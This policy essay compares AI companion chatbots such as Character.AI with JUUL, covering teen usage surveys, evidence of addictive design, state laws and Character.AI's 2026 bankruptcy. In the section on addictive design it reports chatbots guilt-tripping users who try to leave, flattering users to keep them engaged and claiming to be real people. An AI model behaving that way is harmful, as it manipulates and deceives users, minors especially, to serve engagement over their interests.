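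In April 2025 Common Sense Media judged companion apps unsafe for anyone under 18. Its founder, Jim Steyer, said in the group's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) that companies had designed the apps "to create emotional attachment and dependency". He also called them "sticky" in *Why AI ‘Companions’ Are Not Kids’ Friends* (Steyer, 2025). He did not mention JUUL or tobacco in either piece.

Other critics chose different precedents. At the Senate hearing (transcript in Lima-Strong, 2025), Garcia compared chatbots with tobacco, cars without seatbelts and unsafe toys. Senator Dick Durbin recalled his long fight against the tobacco companies and added that the country still had vaping problems. His point was that Congress could defeat a powerful industry, and he did not claim that chatbots worked like e-cigarettes. Forty-four attorneys general wrote to AI companies in August 2025 and drew their lesson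 from social media, where they thought government had acted too slowly (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (Bernstein, 2025), a Brookings commentary published that December, compared the apps with drugs and medical devices.

Some of the same people and organizations were involved in both disputes. Common Sense Media had campaigned against JUUL, Durbin was still writing to the FDA about it in 2025, and North Carolina's attorney general, whose office had won the 2021 settlement, signed the letter on chatbots. They may well have had JUUL in mind, but they didn't make the comparison, so its strength depends on how well the facts match, not on their authority.

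### How many teenagers used companion apps

The most widely quoted figure comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (July 2025), which reported that 72% of about 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 surveyed had tried an AI companion. Surveys of e-cigarette use measured different things, so the higher figure does not by itself show that companions are far more popular than e-cigarettes ever were.

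| What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|
| High-school students who had used any e-cigarette in the past 30 days, 2019 | 27.5% |
| High-school students who vaped and usually used JUUL, 2019 | about 16% |
| Teenagers who had ever used an AI companion, 2025 | 72% |
| Teenagers who used one at least a few times a month, 2025 | just over half |
| Teenagers who had ever used Character.AI, according to the Pew Research Center | about 9% |

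Common Sense Media's survey defined companions broadly. According to Robb's presentation of the survey, it described them as something teenagers could chat with about their day, talk to about their feelings or use for role-play. The questionnaire excluded homework helpers, but a teenager who had once asked ChatGPT about a bad day could reasonably have answered yes. Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* reports that Jacqueline Nesi, a researcher on teenagers and technology, cautioned that the numbers might be slightly inflated for this reason.

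Common Sense Media's figure of 72% for companions alone may be more than slightly inflated. Brookings cites another survey in which 64% of teenagers used chatbots of any kind, and a report that 15% used chatbots for companionship. Questions about having ever tried something naturally produce higher figures than questions about present use, but that is also a reason not to compare the 72% with the vaping figures.

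Using a companion at least a few times a month is the closest match to "current use" in the tobacco surveys. By that measure, companion use, broadly defined, was about twice as common in 2025 as vaping was at its peak. Character.AI was less widespread than JUUL was. About one teenager in 11 had ever used it, whereas JUUL was the usual brand of about one high-school student in six. The age groups differ a little, but not enough to explain that gap.

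Most teenagers who used companions did not seem to be replacing their friends with them. Spark and Stitch Institute reports that 80% of users spent more time with real friends, and that the most common reasons for using a companion were entertainment and curiosity. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that 67% found conversations with AI less satisfying than those with people. Still, a third of users had discussed something important with a companion instead of a person. The share of young people asking chatbots for mental-health advice also rose from about one in eight to one in five within a year, according to RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026).

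### The evidence that the apps are addictive

Addictive design means features that make people use a product more than they intend, or make it hard to stop. Several features of companion apps may fit this definition. Torney told the Senate that the apps constantly validate users' feelings and ask follow-up questions to prolong the conversation. Public Citizen describes notifications telling inactive users that their companion is lonely and misses them. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), ITIF, a think tank usually skeptical of technology regulation, objects to rewards that a child can unlock only by chatting for a certain time.

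Critics focus most on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. Common Sense Media told Axios, for *Mixed messages on AI for teens* (2025), that sycophancy keeps people coming back, which gives companies a reason to leave it in. A study by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, found that people trusted flattering chatbots more and were more willing to use them again.

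Sycophancy can be unintentional. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have traced it to a common training method in which people rate a model's answers. The raters tend to prefer agreement, so the model learns to agree. JUUL's makers, by contrast, chose to add benzoic acid to their liquid. But OpenAI has reduced sycophancy in later versions of ChatGPT, so a company that knows about the problem and does nothing is also making a choice.

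The clearest evidence of manipulative design comes from Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School. (He is not the De Freitas who co-founded Character.AI.) By Public Citizen's account, they examined 1,200 conversations on six companion apps, including Character.AI and Replika, at the moment the user tried to leave. In 37.4% of cases the chatbot responded manipulatively, for example by implying that the user was neglecting it or by describing itself physically holding the user back. These responses often kept people chatting, partly because they felt it would be rude to leave. This fits the definition of addictive design, since people stayed longer than they had intended. But the experiments used adults, and sending a few extra messages doesn't show that someone will find it hard to stay away the next day.

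Longer studies have trouble separating cause from effect. Phang and colleagues, at OpenAI and MIT, followed nearly 1,000 people as they used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, spent less time with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Public Citizen treats this as a sign that chatbots can worsen loneliness, but the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, and people who were already lonely may have talked to ChatGPT more. ChatGPT is also a general assistant, so the results may not apply to an app built for romance and role-play.

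Teenagers' own accounts are better evidence of losing control. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), by researchers at Drexel University, examined posts in which teenagers described using Character.AI. The researchers looked for the usual signs of a behavioral addiction, which are harm to daily life, use as an emotional escape and loss of control, rather than treating long hours as addiction. Drexel University (2026) reported that teenagers worried that their attachments were becoming unhealthy and affecting their lives offline. People who post about a problem are not typical users, so the study can't show how common the problem is, but it makes the whole concern hard to dismiss as adult panic. 404 Media has reported on support groups for people who feel dependent on chatbots.

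Nicotine dependence is much better understood than dependence on companion chatbots, because it involves a known drug, a measurable dose and recognized withdrawal symptoms. Regulators can limit the strength of an e-cigarette liquid, as Britain does, and expect the limit to mean roughly the same thing for every user. Chatbots have no comparable unit. Minutes of use are easy to count, but an hour spent writing a fantasy story with a character is probably different from an hour spent confiding in one.

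Withdrawal is also harder to identify. Psychiatric Times (2026) says that users report grief when an app shuts down or an account disappears, but people grieve over many things they value without having been addicted to them. The lack of a drug doesn't rule out addiction, since psychiatrists recognize gambling disorder, but they did so after decades of research, and companion apps have had only a few years. The evidence supports the claims that some companion apps use addictive design and that some teenagers struggle to stop using them. It does not show how many struggle, or that the apps are as hard to give up as nicotine.

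### Evidence of benefit

Companion apps may also help some of their users. In another Harvard Business School study led by Julian De Freitas, talking to an AI companion reduced adults' loneliness more than watching YouTube did. The sessions lasted 15 minutes and the study ran for a week, so it is good evidence only of short-term relief.

Stanford researchers surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% of whom were lonely. Browning reports that more than 63% said it had reduced their loneliness or anxiety, and according to Public Citizen, 3% credited it with stopping suicidal thoughts. These results are self-reported, and the study had no comparison group of non-users. According to The Markup (2025), Common Sense Media also objected that participants had used Replika for only a month. In Common Sense Media's own survey, some teenagers said companions had taught them to start conversations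 and resolve conflicts, and that they had used these skills with real people.

SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, in which the users who confided most in their companion chatbots had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. Yutong Zhang, who led the research at Stanford, compared companions to a social snack that relieves loneliness briefly without meeting a person's long-term needs. Unhappy people may confide more, so this pattern alone doesn't show that confiding in a chatbot made them unhappy.

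JUUL's health benefit went mainly to adults who would otherwise have smoked, and a teenager who had never smoked got almost none of it. If the benefits of companion apps are real, the lonely teenager most likely to become dependent on one may also be the one who gets the most comfort from it. Keeping minors off the apps would then deprive some of them of a benefit, which was hardly true of keeping them from JUUL.

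### Open to 13-year-olds

Character.AI compares badly with JUUL in that it openly accepted 13-year-olds. Shops could not lawfully sell JUUL to minors, and the company always had to say that it did not want them as customers. Common Sense Media found that Character.AI was the only companion platform it tested that allowed teenagers. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) noted that many of the app's characters were celebrities and fictional figures who appeal to children. One mother told the Senate that Apple's app store had rated the app suitable from age 12 in 2023.

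No law required Character.AI to keep teenagers out, whereas selling JUUL to a 15-year-old was illegal. But because Character.AI admitted teenagers, it couldn't use JUUL's usual defense, that young users had got hold of a product meant for adults. Character.AI knew it was serving minors and could have built protections for them from the start. It added some after the first lawsuits, but Common Sense Media's testers found in 2025 that switching to voice mode sometimes removed them. That November the company stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

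## How the responses to companion apps compare with the JUUL remedies, 2025–2026

Each of the main remedies regulators used against JUUL has a counterpart for companion apps, but by early December 2026 most of these were still proposals, state laws or voluntary steps. The largest change in teenagers' access probably came from Character.AI's own decision to end open-ended chats for minors.

| Remedy used against JUUL | Counterpart for companion apps | Position in early December 2026 |
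|---|---|---|
| FDA authorization before sale | Bernstein's plan for premarket approval and recall | No agency has this power |
| Minimum age for buyers | Character.AI's limits on under-18s; the federal GUARD Act; New York's S 9051 | The company's limits are voluntary; the GUARD Act is a bill; New York's legislature passed S 9051 in June |
| Flavor limits | California, New York and Washington laws on reminders and manipulative features | Enacted |
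| Lawsuits by attorneys general | Kentucky's suit against Character.AI; eight states' suits against OpenAI | Character.AI is bankrupt; the OpenAI suits date from October |

### Approval before sale

Bernstein would make a company show, before launching a companion bot, that it operates within safety guardrails, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. Because many bots are already in use, she considers the power to recall them more urgent. The FDA, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a new agency could order a harmful bot off the market, and companies would have to report harms and changes in how people use their products. Carmakers already carry out some recalls through software updates, and a chatbot company could switch off a dangerous feature the same way.

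Current law does not cover companion apps, because software counts as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use. Bernstein wants regulators to look at a product's effect on health instead. She also argues that a refusal to approve a product need not be final. More than a third of new drug applications first receive a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval. JUUL's application was similarly refused at first and later authorized, although the process took five years.

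Deciding what a companion app has to prove would be harder than it was for JUUL. The FDA could compare JUUL with cigarettes and count the smokers who switched, but a companion app has no such obvious product to replace. Any effect on a teenager's friendships might take years to appear, and the company might change its model several times during a study. Guardrails are much easier to test. Before launch, an agency could pose as a child, raise suicide or sex in scripted conversations, and check the replies. An approval scheme limited to tests like these would be easier to defend than Bernstein's full proposal.

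Senate negotiators have considered a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, it could give the federal government a new power over chatbots while removing the state rules that already apply to them.

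### Age limits

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and said it would lower the limit in stages. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company calling its steps "more conservative than our peers". Families had already sued the company, and senators had introduced the GUARD Act the day before the announcement. Like Character.AI, JUUL acted before any agency ordered it to, when it withdrew its sweet pods.

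A company can reverse a voluntary limit. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general warned that Character.AI's restrictions were incomplete and voluntary, and that a future owner could drop them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

The GUARD Act would make such a limit compulsory nationwide by requiring companies to verify users' ages and keep minors away from bots that simulate human relationships. Congress has spent more effort on other bills. The House passed a package of online child-safety measures by a large majority on June 29, 2026, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences with the Senate left its future unclear. A Senate committee then advanced four of its own proposals on addictive design and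 chatbots. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

By mid-November, senators were hoping to attach a measure on child sexual exploitation to the annual defense bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that Senators Hawley and Durbin had also introduced a bill to stop companies from forcing cases of online harm to minors into private arbitration. The bill would matter for chatbots too, because much of what the public knows about JUUL came from evidence that lawsuits uncovered.

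States have moved faster. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. New York's legislature voted unanimously for S 9051, which would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to minors and let the attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

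Bernstein argues that people should see such bans as recalls, because they take an unsafe design away from children, leave customer-service and travel bots alone, and let the company return with a safer product. Her description fits the New York bill fairly well, since it lists unsafe features that a company could remove, such as emotional appeals. It fits the GUARD Act less well, because that bill targets simulated companionship itself, and a company could comply only by offering minors something other than a companion. Calling the restriction a recall may make it more popular, but a parent or teenager who values the app would still experience it as a ban.

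ITIF opposes blanket bans and mandatory age verification, which it regards as failed ideas from social media. It prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms, so that children keep access to useful tools. Some teenagers report benefits from the apps, which gives this objection some force. Bernstein replies that minors routinely get around parental controls and that companies have little reason to enforce them. Parental controls also require a parent to know about the app, and Megan Garcia learned about her son's chatbot only after his death.

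The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects to even the milder approach when the government requires it. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) criticizes a federal bill on those grounds.

Age limits also put privacy at risk, because a company has to check adults to keep children out. Methods of estimating or checking a user's age, known as age assurance, range from analyzing behavior to scanning a face or an identity card. A shop that checks a JUUL buyer's identification learns that an adult bought nicotine, but a companion app may be able to connect a name or face to months of conversation about sex, illness or despair. The risk would be smaller if an outside service did the check, passed on only whether the user was over 18, and was legally required to delete the rest.

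Some teenagers will evade any check, but Bernstein argues that a rule can still make exclusion the default and penalize companies that do not try. To deal with foreign companies, she would have Apple and Google remove offending apps from their stores and have payment companies refuse to serve them. This would probably work against large, popular apps, but it would do less about websites or companion software that people run on their own computers. Disposable e-cigarettes replaced JUUL, so legislators should be cautious about assuming that teenagers will stop using companion apps when one well-known company leaves.

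### Limits on design features

The nearest equivalent to a flavor rule is a rule about how a chatbot behaves. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for conversations about suicide and self-harm, including referral to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People harmed by violations can sue.

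The condition that the operator must know the user's age is a weakness because it gives companies a reason not to find out. New York's law avoids this problem by requiring operators to remind all users, including adults, that the companion is a program.

Such reminders address one of Garcia's complaints, that characters insisted they were real people. They are less likely to help a user who knows the companion is software and is attached to it anyway. A three-hour interval is also long, since even Public Citizen's high figure for average daily use of Character.AI was about half that.

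Washington's March 2026 law goes further by prohibiting manipulative engagement features. It comes closest to regulating what critics mean by addictive design, and such a rule could plausibly cover the guilt-inducing farewells that the Harvard researchers found. These are a good target for regulation because a tester can count them and a company can remove them without making the chatbot less useful. Sycophancy is much harder to regulate, because a chatbot that comforts a distressed teenager and one that flatters the same teenager to prolong the conversation may produce nearly the same words.

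Free-speech law also becomes a serious obstacle here. Bernstein argues that human-like presentation, flattery and features that prolong use are product functions rather than expression. She cites the Garcia ruling and the March 2026 verdict in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a minor through defective design. But the Garcia judge ruled only provisionally, and neither case tested a law regulating how a company's chatbot may talk.

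A ban for minors could face a similar challenge. The Supreme Court's approval of age checks on pornography sites only partly supports such a ban, because states could already keep pornography from children. In 2011 the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, and role-play with a fictional character looks more like a game than like pornography. Laws that require a factual reminder or a plan for responding to suicidal users should therefore be easier to defend in court than laws against flattery. The FDA did not face this problem in regulating nicotine, because nicotine is not speech.

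### Deciding which chatbots count

A law on companion apps has to define "companion". Character.AI and Replika fit almost any definition. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI are general-purpose products, but some people use them for friendship or emotional support, and they often have the same features as companion apps. A definition based on how companies market their products will miss much of this use, while one based on features such as remembering personal details may restrict a homework assistant that remembers which chapter a student has reached.

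In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, published by NPR in September, McQue (2026) reported that technology companies were trying to shape state rules so that some of their key products would be exempt. Companies have a legitimate interest in a clear definition of a companion chatbot, and a law that treated every chatbot as a companion would be foolish. But an exemption for general assistants could leave out the chatbots that most teenagers use. Puff Bar twice benefited from similar gaps in the tobacco rules.

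Legislators could avoid this problem by regulating the conduct wherever it occurs. They could apply a rule against sexual role-play with children, or against pleading with a child not to leave, to every chatbot, and reserve age limits for products built around simulated relationships. ITIF's preference for targeted safeguards fits this approach, though ITIF also warns that different rules in many states would complicate compliance.

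### Action by the states and the FTC

The attorneys general began by asking companies to change. Besides their August 2025 letter about children, a coalition of them pressed the industry that year to address sycophantic and delusional chatbot replies. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they tested and monitored their chatbots' effects on young people. The FTC uses such orders to gather information, not to accuse companies of breaking the law.

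Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and eight states sued OpenAI in October. Several states had been investigating Character.AI since Garcia's lawsuit, and the Illinois Attorney General said they had identified potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. OpenAI may be a more useful defendant for the states than Character.AI because it is far richer and many more teenagers use its product.

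The states won marketing limits and internal documents from JUUL partly because the company had a profitable business to protect. Character.AI ran out of money before the attorneys general could win comparable terms.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI's parent company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, which lets it keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself under court supervision. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

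The company's accounts suggest that the operational troubles were the main cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarizes figures that 404 Media obtained from Adams's declaration to the court. Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, but its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

Adams's team cut costs by moving to cheaper chips and adapting freely available models instead of building its own. Computing still cost $56.1 million in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, and by August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Legal costs contributed, but the company told the court that the business would have been unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). Activists and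 regulators were not the main cause of its failure, though losing minors' open-ended chats probably reduced revenue.

These figures also complicate the claim that Character.AI profited from compulsive use. JUUL earned money on every pod, whereas Character.AI paid for the computing power behind every message and lost money on heavy users who paid nothing. That changed somewhat when Character.AI introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, since both can bring in more money the longer people stay.

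The sale soon became a dispute about privacy. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition was incorporated on November 13, and the next day Character.AI chose its $10 million offer for the app and user data as the opening bid. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge made Character.AI name the bidder's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. The attorneys general had asked for nine conditions on any sale, but *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's 48-page standard contract for bidders included none of them.

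On November 23 a larger group of 42 attorneys general challenged the plan. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) says the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data included sexual conversations, chats with "therapist" characters, users' internet addresses and risk scores for people the company had flagged. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could have ignored deletion requests and resold the data, although Character.AI had told users it would not sell their personal information.

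Character.AI announced the result of its bankruptcy auction on December 2. Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Together the bids come to about a twentieth of the company's $1 billion valuation in 2023.

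According to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or the data associated with them. This is a real concession to the attorneys general, but it may not protect teenagers who gave a false age when they signed up, because the company could have recorded them as adults. Adults' chat histories will transfer so that users can keep their characters and conversations. The company did not announce what will happen to the minors' chats.

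Smirks and Pangs, the buyer, has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety and privacy standards. JUUL's 2023 settlements went further by binding its founders in any later nicotine business they controlled. The bankruptcy judge could make the buyer's promises enforceable by writing them into the order approving the sale. The hearing is set for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete the sale around December 31.
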